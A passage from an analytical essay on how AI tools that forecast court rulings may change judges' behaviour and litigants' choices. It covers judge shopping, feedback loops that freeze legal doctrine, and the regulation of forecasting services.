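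Judges could also lower the predicted risk of reversal by rewording a ruling without changing its result, because the Brazilian models use only the ruling's wording. A judge could also exploit appeal courts' deference on questions of fact. Suppose the supplier's case from the first section also depended on what the parties had agreed orally. The judge could decide the case by disbelieving the supplier's witness instead of interpreting the contract clause. The ruling would be much less likely to be reversed but no more likely to be correct, and the meaning of the clause would remain unsettled.

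The chance of reversal also depends on things other than the quality of the ruling. Sen's *Is Justice Really Blind?* (2014) found that appeal courts reverse Black federal trial judges up to ten percentage points more often than white ones. The gap remained after Sen accounted for the judges' experience, education and professional ratings and the make-up of the appeal panels. Cohen and Dehejia found that reversals also depend partly on which party's president nominated the panel and the trial judge, most strongly in ideological cases.

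If a tool is trained on records in which Black judges are reversed more often than white judges, it could predict a higher risk of reversal for a Black judge than for a white colleague who makes the same ruling. If both tried equally hard to avoid reversal, the Black judge would have to be more cautious. Pressure to avoid reversal could also favour litigants who can afford to appeal, as in Hübert's model of trial judges who dislike being reversed.

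Fewer reversals would therefore be weak evidence of better judging. A court could ask independent judges to review a sample of rulings, including some that nobody appealed. If the reviewers also found fewer errors, the forecasts would be helping judges learn. If reversals fell while the error rate stayed the same, and more rulings depended on which witness the judge believed, the judges would probably be writing their rulings to avoid reversal.

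### When a judge's record is public

Judges can look up their own records in the analytics sold to lawyers, and may start to decide cases more like their colleagues or try to protect their own statistics. A reporting requirement known as the six-month list shows that publicity affects American federal judges even though they have life tenure and fixed salaries.

Twice a year, the federal courts publish each trial judge's backlog of motions pending for more than six months and cases more than three years old. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) examined all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each list. The list shortened the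 average wait for a decision on a motion by ten to thirty days, but lengthened the wait for some motions with the most distant deadlines.

Magistrate Judge N. Reid Neureiter explained that a law clerk may decide a motion filed in May can wait, because it cannot appear on the list of overdue motions until the following March (Colorado Politics, 2023). In March 2023, most judges in the Colorado federal trial court had fewer than ten overdue motions each, and some had none.

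Petkun's *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (2026) found that judges resolved the matters most exposed to the list about 14% faster than the least exposed. Later delays cancelled out part of this gain, leaving an overall time saving of only about 4%. Appeal courts were also more likely to reverse the rulings in the most exposed matters. De Figueiredo and his co-authors likewise found evidence of more errors, which they call only suggestive.

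*Nudges for Judges* (2021) offers a simple model of why publicity might have this effect. A judge divides effort between speed, a₁, and procedural fairness, a₂, and b is the strength of the incentive that the list creates. If the public can see speed but not fairness, and more effort on one leaves less for the other, then

∂a₁/∂b > 0 and ∂a₂/∂b < 0

A stronger incentive leads judges to put more effort into speed and less into fairness. According to Jotwell, the former federal judge Nancy Gertner feared more specifically that the list leads judges to take steps they would otherwise avoid, such as dismissing cases.

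Published forecasting data may affect judges differently from published data on delay, because almost everyone agrees that delay is bad, but nobody knows what share of motions a judge should grant. Much of the gap between a judge's grant rate and the court's average, the obvious target, may be due to chance. If a judge decides 30 motions and would grant 40% of them in the long run, chance alone could produce a recorded rate from about 23% to 57%. A judge who saw a rate of 25% and began granting more motions might therefore be correcting a problem that doesn't exist.

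Published reversals give a clearer signal. Law360's *Study Shines Light On Excessive NY Prison Sentences* reports that the non-profit Scrutinize and a New York University law centre identified at least 140 New York trial judges whose sentences appeal courts had found excessive over 16 years. Appeal courts had cut sentences imposed by the 12 judges with the most such findings by a total of 1,246 years. These figures cover sentences imposed before the report, so they do not show how judges reacted to it. A judge on the list might become more careful about long sentences, or might shorten all of them, including those nobody would have considered excessive.

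Publicity might make judges more consistent or only move their grant rates towards the average. To distinguish the two, independent lawyers could rate a sample of motions as strong or weak without knowing which judge decided them. If judges had become more consistent, they would agree more often about motions of similar strength, and strong motions would still succeed far more often than weak ones. If they had only moved towards the average, their grant rates would converge, but the gap in success rates between strong and weak motions would shrink.

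### Alerts when a ruling departs from the norm

Chinese courts reportedly use software that compares a judge's draft ruling with rulings in similar cases and raises an alert if it differs too much. Such an alert puts more pressure on a judge than a public statistic does, because it concerns one identifiable ruling, arrives while the judge can still change that ruling, and may go to a superior with influence over the judge's career.

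Alerts can catch mistakes, such as a sentence well above the usual range that a judge imposed because they overlooked a rule. Ho, one of the researchers in the sentencing study that Tulane University describes, similarly recommends encouraging American judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from AI advice, partly to make them aware of unconscious bias.

The weakness of this approach is that it checks only for rulings that differ from the norm. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and departs from the usual result in 60 of them, 30 times for good reasons and 30 times by mistake. If the alerts lead the judge to abandon half of each kind, they remove 15 mistakes and create 15 new ones. The judge may also have wrongly applied the usual result in another 40 cases with unusual facts. The software raises no alert in those cases, and the extra work of explaining a departure may make such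 mistakes more common.

Judges may also resist tools that predict their decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research by Angèle Christin, who observed prosecutors and judges using a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Legal professionals felt that such tools could be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion, so some resisted them. In China, a judge might resist by describing a case so that the software compares it with more convenient precedents.

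American judges' willingness to override risk scores is weak evidence of how Chinese judges treat alerts. A federal judge with life tenure can ignore software without personal consequences, but a judge whose superiors receive the alerts may not feel able to. The effect of an alert may therefore depend more on who else sees it than on how accurate the software is.

A court system could measure the effect of alerts by generating them for every draft but showing them to judges in only a random half of cases. Independent judges would then review the flagged rulings from both halves without knowing which judges had seen an alert. Useful alerts would reduce unjustified departures and leave justified ones in place. If both kinds fell by the same proportion, the alerts would be making judges conform whether or not their departures were justified.

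### Choosing a judge by forecast

Parties can also use a forecast about a judge to decide where to sue. New Atlas' *The art of "judge shopping" is now a precise science* describes Pre/Dicta, a product that predicts rulings in American civil cases from judges' past decisions and biographies, including their wealth, education and political affiliation. It does not use the law or the facts of the case. The company claimed 86% accuracy in 2023, but that figure means little unless we know how often the most common ruling occurs.

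Litigants were choosing judges long before they could buy predictions of how those judges would rule. New Atlas gives the example of anti-abortion groups that filed their challenge to an abortion drug's approval in Amarillo, Texas, where the only federal judge was deeply conservative. They did not need software to predict his views. Forecasts are more likely to matter in ordinary commercial cases, where few people know how the available judges differ.

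Litigants find it harder to choose an appeal panel, because courts normally select the judges after the appeal arrives. But the choice of trial court also determines which appeal court will hear the case. Appeals in lawsuits filed in Texas go to the Fifth Circuit, and appeals in those filed in Maryland, where the drug regulator has its headquarters, go to the Fourth. A party that expects to appeal could therefore use forecasts for both the trial court and the appeal court when deciding where to file.

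Judges can appear to have changed when claimants have only started steering cases to the judges more likely to rule for them. Suppose a court has two judges who hear equal numbers of cases, and one grants a certain motion 30% of the time while the other grants it 60% of the time. The court's overall rate is 45%. If claimants learn to steer 80% of their cases to the second judge, the rate rises to 54%, although both judges decide as before.

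Judges might change in response to the cases they attract. A judge who hears many patent disputes may become better at deciding them, and parties who choose the judge for that expertise help the court. But a judge whom parties choose for being sympathetic will mostly hear from people who expect to win, and may rarely face arguments that would test the judge's views. Some judges might also change their procedures to attract more of the cases they enjoy.

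A court could test whether parties steer cases to a popular judge for the judge's expertise or sympathy by randomly reassigning some of those cases. If parties choose the judge for expertise, independent reviewers should find more errors in the reassigned cases than in those the judge kept. If the main difference is that claimants win the reassigned cases less often, sympathy would be the better explanation.

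Random assignment would also remove most of the advantage of a forecast. A Pakistani court order described by Nukta cites automated case assignment in China and Kazakhstan and random assignment in Europe as ways to reduce judge shopping. In the United States, Senator Mazie Hirono proposed in 2023 to send cases with national implications to a single federal trial court in Washington. France has instead restricted forecasts by banning the profiling of individual judges. Unlike France's ban, limits on the choice of judge also work against parties who rely on reputation and gossip.

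### When more filings make courts stricter

Finally, prediction tools may change how judges behave by increasing the number of cases. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that courts respond to a surge of litigation by adjusting "legal thermostats", meaning rules of procedure and law that they can tighten to reduce the number of cases. Judges might demand more exacting evidence, raise the standard of proof or treat more claims as too trivial to consider. People who could finally afford to bring a case would then have fewer rights to enforce.

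Arbel builds on Orin Kerr's theory that American courts adjust the constitutional rules on police searches when new technology upsets the balance between the police and the public. Arbel thinks courts can avoid tightening the rules on lawsuits by using AI to handle more cases. He relies on historical parallels to predict what judges may do, and he focuses more on AI that makes litigation cheaper than on AI that forecasts results. But the same chatbots do both, and the number of lawsuits filed by people without lawyers in American federal trial courts has already risen steeply.

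The most relevant evidence comes from a surge of cases that began reaching the federal appeal courts in 2002. The cases came from a single federal agency and were mostly about immigration. Two of the courts took most of them, and their caseloads grew by more than 40%. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that these two overloaded courts began to reverse trial judges less often in ordinary civil appeals, a separate group of cases whose strength the surge should not have affected.

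If AI brought a similar surge of appeals, people who had never used a chatbot could find it harder to win. They would have no way of knowing why, because the written standard of review would not have changed. Huang calls such unannounced differences between courts "silent splits".

In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) tested the same idea from the other direction, by examining whether adding judges to American state appeal courts increased reversals. Using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 courts, Howell estimated that each additional judge raised the reversal rate by 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 1.31). If each judge has the same effect, a six-judge expansion like Michigan's in 1974 could have lowered the rate by up to about two points or raised it by up to about eight.

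Only four of the courts grew by four or more judges at once, and the software that classified the outcomes disagreed with manual checks about 14% of the time. Howell also reproduced Huang's result in Huang's original data, but not in the larger public database used for Howell's main study. Howell blames the quality of that database, but the discrepancy makes Huang's finding less certain.

Two other studies support the broader claim that workload affects how judges decide. In 2012, two of Israel's six magistrates' court districts gained additional senior registrars, for reasons unrelated to their judges' performance. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, found that judges with fewer cases put more work into each one, and that plaintiffs won more often. Ash and MacLeod (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, found that judges on American state supreme courts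 wrote better-researched opinions when they had more time, and that later judges cited those opinions more.

Howell suspects that overloaded appeal judges use the low overall success rate as a shortcut and affirm unless something stands out. If so, they are applying the same crude forecast to every appellant. A tool that estimated each appeal's chances could do better by helping busy judges choose which appeals to examine first. In the Brazilian example, if judges read the 215 appeals with favourable forecasts most carefully, they would cover about half of the appeals that deserve to succeed. But the 103 deserving appeals with unfavourable forecasts might then receive even less attention than they do now.

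If most of the new filings had no merit, stricter rules that require people to state specific facts could protect everyone else's access to the judges' time. Huang's method could test this because it follows a group of cases that the surge did not change. If the success rate of those cases held steady while more of the new filings failed, the rules would be screening out weak cases. If success rates fell in both groups, the courts would probably be giving each case less attention.

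### Finding out whether judges have changed

Researchers could test whether commercial analytics changes judges' behaviour by comparing state courts before and after the analytics company Gavelytics began covering them, using courts it had not yet reached as a control group. According to New Atlas, Gavelytics launched in 2017 and covered state courts in 25 American states by 2022.

Differences in results between judges in the same court would be a better measure than the average result, which may change because litigants with forecasts bring and settle different cases. If the court assigns cases at random, every judge receives a similar mix, and a change in what people file affects all of them alike. Smaller differences after the company arrived would suggest that the judges were converging. The researchers would have to count every case assigned to each judge, including those that settled,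 since parties may settle because of who their judge is.

Researchers would also need to ask judges whether they had ever seen their own figures. If few had, any convergence probably came from something else, such as the pandemic, new legislation or changes in who sits on the bench. Researchers could then use blind reviews of rulings from before and after to determine whether judges who had moved closer together were making fewer mistakes.

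## How forecasts can alter the data and the law they learn from

Developers keep outcome prediction tools up to date by retraining them on recent rulings. Once litigants use a tool to decide which appeals to bring, or judges consult it before they rule, some of those rulings will reflect its earlier forecasts. A mistaken forecast could then distort the records needed to detect the mistake.

No one seems to have measured such a feedback loop in a court yet, so the reasons for concern come from theory and worked examples.

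### Performative prediction

A forecast is performative if people act on it and thereby change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. In its main example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Some forecasts are self-defeating instead. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) give a legal example in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*: if software shows that one court suits certain parties better, they will flock to it and overload it.

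Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the cases and results that arise while people are using that model. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a case Z. At each retraining, the developer picks the settings with the lowest average loss on data that arose under the last version:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged:

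θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for certain well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. In symbols, the condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change by a given amount. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point, so a high γ means that the data leave little doubt about the best settings. β limits how much a shift in the data can alter the corrections the model receives in training. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that fraction is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

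When people react too strongly to forecasts, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. In another of the 2020 paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is above one half and always 1 if it is below, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 for ever. Appeals could behave a little like this if a high forecast attracted many weak appeals and a low one deterred all but the strongest.

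### Why a stable point can still be wrong

A third example from Perdomo and colleagues, about a biased coin, can be adapted to appeals. Suppose half of a court's appeals are strong and half are weak. If the judges saw no forecasts, 70% of the strong appeals and 30% of the weak ones would succeed. But the judges do see forecasts, and these push each type's success rate further from 50%, by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%.

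A tool trained on the old results forecasts 70% and 30%. Both forecasts are 20 points from 50%, so the success rates move by five points, to 75% and 25%. The developer retrains the tool, the new forecasts move the rates again, and the process settles at about 76.7% and 23.3%. The forecasts now match the success rates exactly, so testing the tool on new rulings would reveal no fault. But about seven in every hundred weak appeals fail only because of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arise under a stable model never contradict it.

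A stable model is also not always the most accurate one. In the same example, forecasts of 90% and 10% would push the success rates to 80% and 20%. These forecasts are poorly calibrated, but their average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because lopsided results are easier to forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who tuned a tool only to reduce its error on live results could end up with one whose forecasts are too extreme.

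A well-calibrated tool can also be useless. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that developers can always find calibrated forecasts, however people react to them, but that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in results. To take an extreme case, if a court tossed a coin whenever the forecast was 50%, a tool that gave every appeal 50% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict which appeals would succeed.

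### A pessimistic forecast that nobody tests

Suppose a new type of appeal has a true success rate of 30%, but only two of the first 20 appeals succeed. A result that low or lower occurs by chance about one time in 28. The tool predicts the observed rate of 10%, which is below the 13.6% needed to make an appeal worthwhile in the earlier examples with modest costs, so people who trust the tool don't appeal. With no new results, each retraining produces 10% again.

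Each person who gives up forgoes 1,800 on average (3,000 − 700 − 500). If 100 people a year face such a ruling and all give up, 30 rulings that the appeal court would have changed stand each year. The developer can't discover the error by checking calibration, because no one given a 10% forecast appeals.

An estimate that is too high tends to correct itself. If ten of the first 20 appeals had succeeded, the tool would report 50%, people would keep appealing, and the estimate would drift down towards 30%. A tool that covers many types of appeal will therefore tend to be too pessimistic overall. Among 280 types with a true success rate of 30%, people would stop bringing about ten types after 20 appeals of each. They would stop bringing more types if the developer updated the tool after every appeal, since three wins in 20 followed by three more losses would also take the estimate below the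 threshold.

Lenders have the same problem, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that a model trained only on accepted cases can end up as far as possible from the model that complete data would produce, even if nobody reacts to its forecasts. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one in ten, learns only from those results, and ends up giving the other nine the lowest possible score.

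The loop becomes stronger if the records count abandoned cases as losses, as Lera and colleagues' data did with dismissals. A comment in the Budapest Business Journal warns that parties who abandon a case because software has identified a biased judge make the judge's pattern more visible to the software next time, but this would happen only if the data counted those cases as losses. In the example, if ten more people filed appeals and withdrew after seeing the 10% forecast, and the tool counted them as failures, its estimate would fall to 6.7%.

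The example rests on the strong assumptions that everyone consults the same tool, obeys it and faces the same costs, and that the tool relies on only 20 appeals. If a few people appealed anyway, and their appeals were typical, about five more results would on average raise the estimate above 13.6%. The developer could also combine the 20 results with the success rate for appeals in general. Giving the Brazilian average of 21% the weight of 20 further appeals produces an estimate of 15.5%, which is high enough for people to keep appealing. Two wins in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, and displaying this range would show users how uncertain the estimate is.

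But the people who ignore forecasts may not be typical. Some will gain from delay or owe nothing if they lose, and many of their appeals may be weak. If only 10% of those appeals succeed, the tool will keep forecasting a 10% chance of success no matter how many the court hears. The loop is most plausible for rare types of appeal, and for groups of people who nearly all rely on the same source of advice.

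### A court that follows the forecast

Forecasts can also change the results of appeals that reach a court. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, classifies this separately as an outcome feedback loop.

Suppose that a court decides half of its appeals of a certain type on the merits, and in the other half simply adopts the tool's yes/no forecast. The tool forecasts whichever result was more common in the latest rulings, and gives the same forecast for every appeal of this type. Let m be the share of appeals that the judges would allow if they decided every case unaided, and let v be 1 if the forecast is "reverse" and 0 if it is "affirm". Then

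reversal rate = 0.5m + 0.5v

Before the court uses the tool, it reverses in 30% of these appeals. The tool forecasts "affirm" in each one and is right 70% of the time. Once the court uses the tool, reversals fall to 15% and the tool's accuracy rises to 85%. The developer could advertise the improvement, although the model is no better and the court now rejects half of the appeals it would have allowed. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions influence outcomes.

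Suppose a new statute makes these appeals much stronger, and m rises to 60%. The court would reverse in most of them without the tool, but with it the court reverses in only 30%. "Affirm" is still the more common result, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. Even if every appeal deserved to succeed, the court would reverse in only 50%, which is not a majority.

If the forecast had begun as "reverse", the same appeals, with m at 60%, would produce a reversal rate of 80%, which would also confirm the forecast. Two courts with identical appeals could therefore settle at reversal rates of 30% and 80% just because their starting forecasts differed.

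The strength of this loop depends on how often the court follows the tool. The table shows this for a forecast that starts as "affirm".

| Share of appeals in which the court follows the forecast | Merits (m) above which the forecast changes to "reverse" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | It never changes |

American judges' modest response to risk scores suggests that judges are more likely to follow a forecast in 10% of appeals than in 50%. At 10%, the forecast would be stuck only if the success rate on the merits were between 50% and 56%. A small claims court with thousands of similar appeals might follow a forecast much more often.

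The example also assumes that the court never changes how much it relies on the tool, that the mix of appeals stays the same, and that no higher court intervenes. Real judges might stop trusting a tool that kept recommending "affirm" in strong appeals. A real tool would also usually distinguish between appeals of the same type, so it might forecast "reverse" for some of them.

A court that followed calibrated probabilities would adjust to the new statute. Suppose the tool reports last year's reversal rate as a probability, and the court gives that figure and the merits equal weight. If the share of appeals that deserve reversal on the merits rises from 30% to 60%, the reversal rate climbs to 45% in the first year, then to 52.5%, 56%, 58% and 59%, with the remaining gap halving each year. A probability works better than a yes/no forecast because it changes whenever the reversal rate does,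 whereas a yes/no forecast stays the same until the majority outcome changes.

The adjustment is much slower if the tool also learns from old rulings. If its training data included ten years of earlier results, with every year weighted equally, the reversal rate would reach only 47% in the fifth year. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) quotes the researcher Reuben Binns on this difference between software and case law. A new precedent can supersede an old one immediately, but in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". A developer could discard the older rulings when the law changes, but would first have to notice the change and identify every type of appeal it affects.

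### From skewed data to a law that stops changing

Judges in common law systems develop the law through the cases people bring. If lawyers and litigants bring only the kinds of claim that have succeeded before, judges will see few new facts or arguments, and the next version of the tool, trained on their rulings, will be even less likely to rate an unusual claim highly. This is legal endogeneity, in which the law's outputs determine its inputs. The term comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who used it for how organisations shape the meaning of the laws meant to regulate them.

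Such a loop could prevent changes like the one in American sexual harassment law. In the mid-1970s several trial judges ruled that harassment at work was not sex discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Appeal courts reversed some of those rulings from 1977 onwards, and the Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in 1986. A tool trained in 1976 on the trial rulings would have predicted that the next claimant would probably lose. The law changed because women and their lawyers appealed anyway, much as El Dorado County did in *Elisa B.* after losing in the Court of Appeal.

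Engstrom and Gelbach warn that automated prediction could end up "draining the law of its capacity to adapt to new developments". They also expect fewer public occasions to argue about what a rule means. They think people might stop seeing the courts as a legitimate way to settle social conflicts if computers did most of the settling, even with perfectly accurate forecasts.

In their article, they also doubt that forecasts will work well enough to have such effects, at least for choosing a court, because collecting the records is expensive, decided cases are not a random sample, and people change their behaviour once they have forecasts. They accept, though, that forecasts could become right "in equilibrium", a legal version of a stable point, if enough people act on them. The forecasts would then stay useful as long as no large shock hit the system. The example court performs worst after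 such a shock, when the new statute arrives.

Markou argues that prediction moves legal discretion to the people who choose a model's inputs, training data and thresholds, rather than removing it. In the example, the reversal rate five years after the statute is 30%, 47% or 59%, depending on whether the developer chose a yes/no forecast, a probability based on the whole archive or one based on the previous year. This seemingly technical choice, which nobody argued about in court, affects appellants as much as a change in the law.

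### Who could keep the law moving

Lawyers who look for test cases are the most obvious safeguard against the filings loop. A campaigning organisation may want to bring a claim because courts have always rejected it. Since about five typical appeals would, on average, correct the mistaken 10% forecast, a few determined lawyers could reopen a whole type of appeal. But they choose issues that matter to their cause. An obscure rule about how an agency calculates a benefit may never be the subject of a test case, even if it affects thousands of people. Test cases also do little about the loop that runs through decisions, because a court that follows the tool in half of its appeals would also follow it in half of the new ones.

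Legislatures can change a rule without waiting for a case, and they can undo a line of rulings that a feedback loop has distorted. But legislators often learn that a rule works badly because someone loses in court and protests. If forecasts persuade such people not to appeal, legislators may not learn of the problem. Courts must also interpret any new statute, and the example shows how a tool trained on rulings under the old statute could hinder them.

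Better models may weaken the loop by assessing arguments that have no close precedent. Markou doubts that they can, because he thinks machine learning can imitate how courts correct past errors but not how legal language extends an old rule to new facts and so breaks with precedent. His criticism is strong against models that learn only from recorded outcomes, but weaker against a general language model, which can read a new argument, compare it with rulings in other fields and explain why the analogy might persuade a judge.

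Forecasting whether judges will accept the analogy is harder. Eric Alston and William Lehr argue in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), that some cases can't be resolved with the information available when the judge must decide. In some, social or technological change has produced facts that the law did not anticipate. In others, the facts are settled but the legal standard is too imprecise to give an answer. They claim that computation can't replace judgment in such cases because the answer depends on values that people still dispute. A tool could still identify such a case and report that it has little basis for an estimate, which would discourage fewer people than a confident forecast of a 10% chance of success.

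Even a model that reasons perfectly about new arguments would have to predict decisions that forecasts had influenced. If judges follow the tool's old forecasts, the most accurate forecast for a good new argument is that it will lose.

### Alarie's case for predictable law

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto who co-founded the tax forecasting company Blue J, takes nearly the opposite view. He considers uncertainty a defect of the law. "Uncertainty about facts and law drives litigation," he told the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Alarie and Abdi Aidid look forward to a time when nearly every legal question has an immediate and just answer. According to Markou's summary, they argue that uncertainty lets powerful parties exploit vague rules, makes legal advice too expensive for most people and makes results depend on the parties'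 wealth. They cite their own models of one American tax doctrine, which are more than 90% accurate, as evidence that prediction is feasible.

Alarie's vision includes a response to the problem of missing data. According to a summary from York University, he expects trials only in cases where the algorithm cannot make a confident prediction, and those rulings would then go back into the algorithm. Courts would spend their time where the law is unclear, and the tool would gain data on the kinds of cases it predicts least confidently.

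Lera and colleagues' first-instance results give this proposal some support. Few of their forecasts were confident, so courts would still have plenty of uncertain cases from which to develop the law. But 3% to 5% of the confident forecasts were wrong. If nobody litigated those cases, the data would never show the errors, just as nobody tests the 10% forecast in the filings example. Sending a small random share of cases with confident forecasts to trial would fix this, but somebody would have to pay for trials that most of the parties expected to lose.

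Alarie also imagines statutes that make an algorithm's result the law itself, subject to judicial review and changes by the legislature. In the formula for the court's reversal rate, that would mean the court follows the tool in every case. The tool would then be 100% accurate whatever the merits of the appeals, and only judicial review could reveal a mistake.

Markou agrees that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but replies that uncertainty is how legal categories adapt to a changing society. Weber, in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, also accepts that perfect predictability would make the legal system more efficient in a narrow sense, but warns of unintended consequences. Alarie has not been persuaded, and has since written *Superjustice* with Samuel Becher. According to its description in *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026), the book offers a "dynamic,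 responsive framework" in place of a single rule for everyone. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance* reports that he believes legal scholarship has become too pessimistic.

His argument is strongest where it compares forecasts with the courts as they are. Before employment lawyers could buy viability scores, they were already turning away discrimination claims because of past results. If a published forecast discourages people, outsiders can at least check it, which they can't do with a lawyer's hunch. His argument is weakest where it treats predictability as a sign of good law, because the court in the example became more predictable when it began rejecting appeals it should have allowed.

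### Cheaper cases and faster change

AI could also speed up legal change by bringing more disputes to court. Thompson expects this in accident law, where the parties usually have no contract. In contract and property law, he finds that AI makes it cheaper to write a detailed contract, which prevents disputes, but also makes it cheaper to go to court, which gives people less reason to write one. He expects fewer court cases in fields such as large building projects, where any gap in a contract can be expensive, and more in the sale of mass consumer goods.

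Thompson mentions only in passing that AI might change what the parties expect from a trial. The settlement condition in Priest and Klein's model can show why that matters. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 10,000 is at stake, settling costs nothing and each side pays its own costs. To find the room for settlement, multiply the sum at stake by the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, then subtract the result from the combined cost of a trial. If the room for settlement is negative, the parties go to court.

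| Situation | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Combined costs | Room for settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 50% | 1,600 | 600 |
| AI halves the costs | 60% | 50% | 800 | −200 |
| AI halves the costs and both trust the same forecast | 55% | 55% | 800 | 800 |

Cheaper litigation can bring a dispute to court, where a judge may reconsider the rule, but a forecast shared by both sides can lead them to settle privately, which doesn't change the law for anyone else. Whether AI speeds up or slows down the law's development may depend on whether cheap drafting or shared forecasts spread faster. So far, cheap drafting seems to be spreading faster, judging by the rise in American lawsuits by people without lawyers.

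The theory that repeated challenges gradually remove bad rules works less well if judges follow forecasts based on past results. In the earlier example, twenty independent challenges, each with a 5% chance of success, had a 64% chance of overturning an outdated rule. If the court adopts a forecast of "affirm" in half of them, each challenge's chance falls to 2.5% and the combined chance falls to about 40%. Thompson's model also has no way to remove a rule that is unfair but efficient, in the theory's sense of imposing no needless costs.

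### How to tell whether a loop is operating

Nobody has observed either loop, perhaps partly because few courts or litigants rely on forecasts yet. Companies already sell forecasts of judges' rulings to lawyers, so *Will AI transform law?*, an article by critics of predictive AI, understates the commercial market when it describes such prediction as confined to research. But there is little evidence of how often those forecasts change a decision.

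Researchers could test for the filings loop by checking the results of people who appealed without seeing a forecast. If the tool estimates a 10% chance of winning, fifty typical appeals by such people should produce about five wins. Fifteen wins would show that the tool was deterring people from appeals with a much better chance than it estimated. A fall in appeals after a low forecast would not be enough evidence, because an accurate forecast has the same effect. Researchers could also look for types of appeal in which the tool's estimate has not changed for years because no new results have arrived.

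To check whether forecasts are influencing decisions, a developer could keep an old version of the tool, never retrain it, and go on testing it on new rulings. Its accuracy would normally fall as the law changes. If its accuracy rose soon after judges gained access to its forecasts, the judges might be following them. A change in the mix of appeals could also raise its accuracy, so a court would get a clearer answer by hiding the forecasts from its judges in a random half of cases. In the example, judges would reverse in 30% of the appeals without a forecast and 15% of those with one, and about 120 appeals in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the judges followed the tool in only a tenth of cases, the rates would be 30% and 27%, and the court would need about 3,500 appeals in each half.

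A sudden change in the law would offer another test. After a statute or a higher court's ruling strengthened one type of appeal, researchers could compare how quickly reversals rose in courts that used forecasts and in similar courts that didn't. A persistent lag in the courts that used forecasts would suggest that old results were holding the judges back. If the change also brought more appeals to the other courts but not to these, both loops might be at work.

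## Rules and safeguards

Few laws mention outcome prediction. Most of the rules that apply to it come from laws on lawyers, consumer products, personal data or courts. As a result, a litigant may be allowed to use a forecast that a judge is forbidden to use.

### Who may give a forecast

In most American states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's situation, and doing so without a licence can be a crime. States define legal practice differently, and it is often unclear whether giving a user a percentage counts. Telling a user that courts reversed in 20% of similar appeals looks like publishing information, but telling them that the judge misread their contract and that an appeal court would probably agree looks like giving advice. McBride quotes the observation that the output of legal software increasingly "resembles regulated activities that constitute legal practice".

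A developer can reduce its legal risk by selling only to lawyers, who are then responsible for the advice, or by giving the public only a number and a disclaimer. Neither approach helps the losing party much. Lawyers in Mexico City apparently kept forecasts from their clients, and a number alone does not show users what the tool overlooked. Rules meant to protect people from bad advice may therefore lead developers to offer the least informative kind of forecast.

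After a federal judge ruled that a program for writing wills and contracts amounted to practising law without a licence, the Texas legislature in 1999 exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption makes forecasts easier to offer, but the disclaimer does not make them accurate.

England restricts only a few "reserved" legal activities, such as conducting litigation, so anyone may tell a losing party their chances on appeal. Software that also runs the case comes closer to conducting litigation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable.

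Reform through the American courts has been harder. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who are not lawyers to advise New Yorkers sued over debts, and argued that the state's licensing rules violated free speech. It won a preliminary injunction in 2022, but in September 2025 a federal appeal court set the injunction aside and told the lower court to apply a less demanding test to the rules. The case concerned human advisers, but a software company making the same argument would face the same obstacle.

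Consumer protection law targets false claims rather than unlicensed advice. The Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence.

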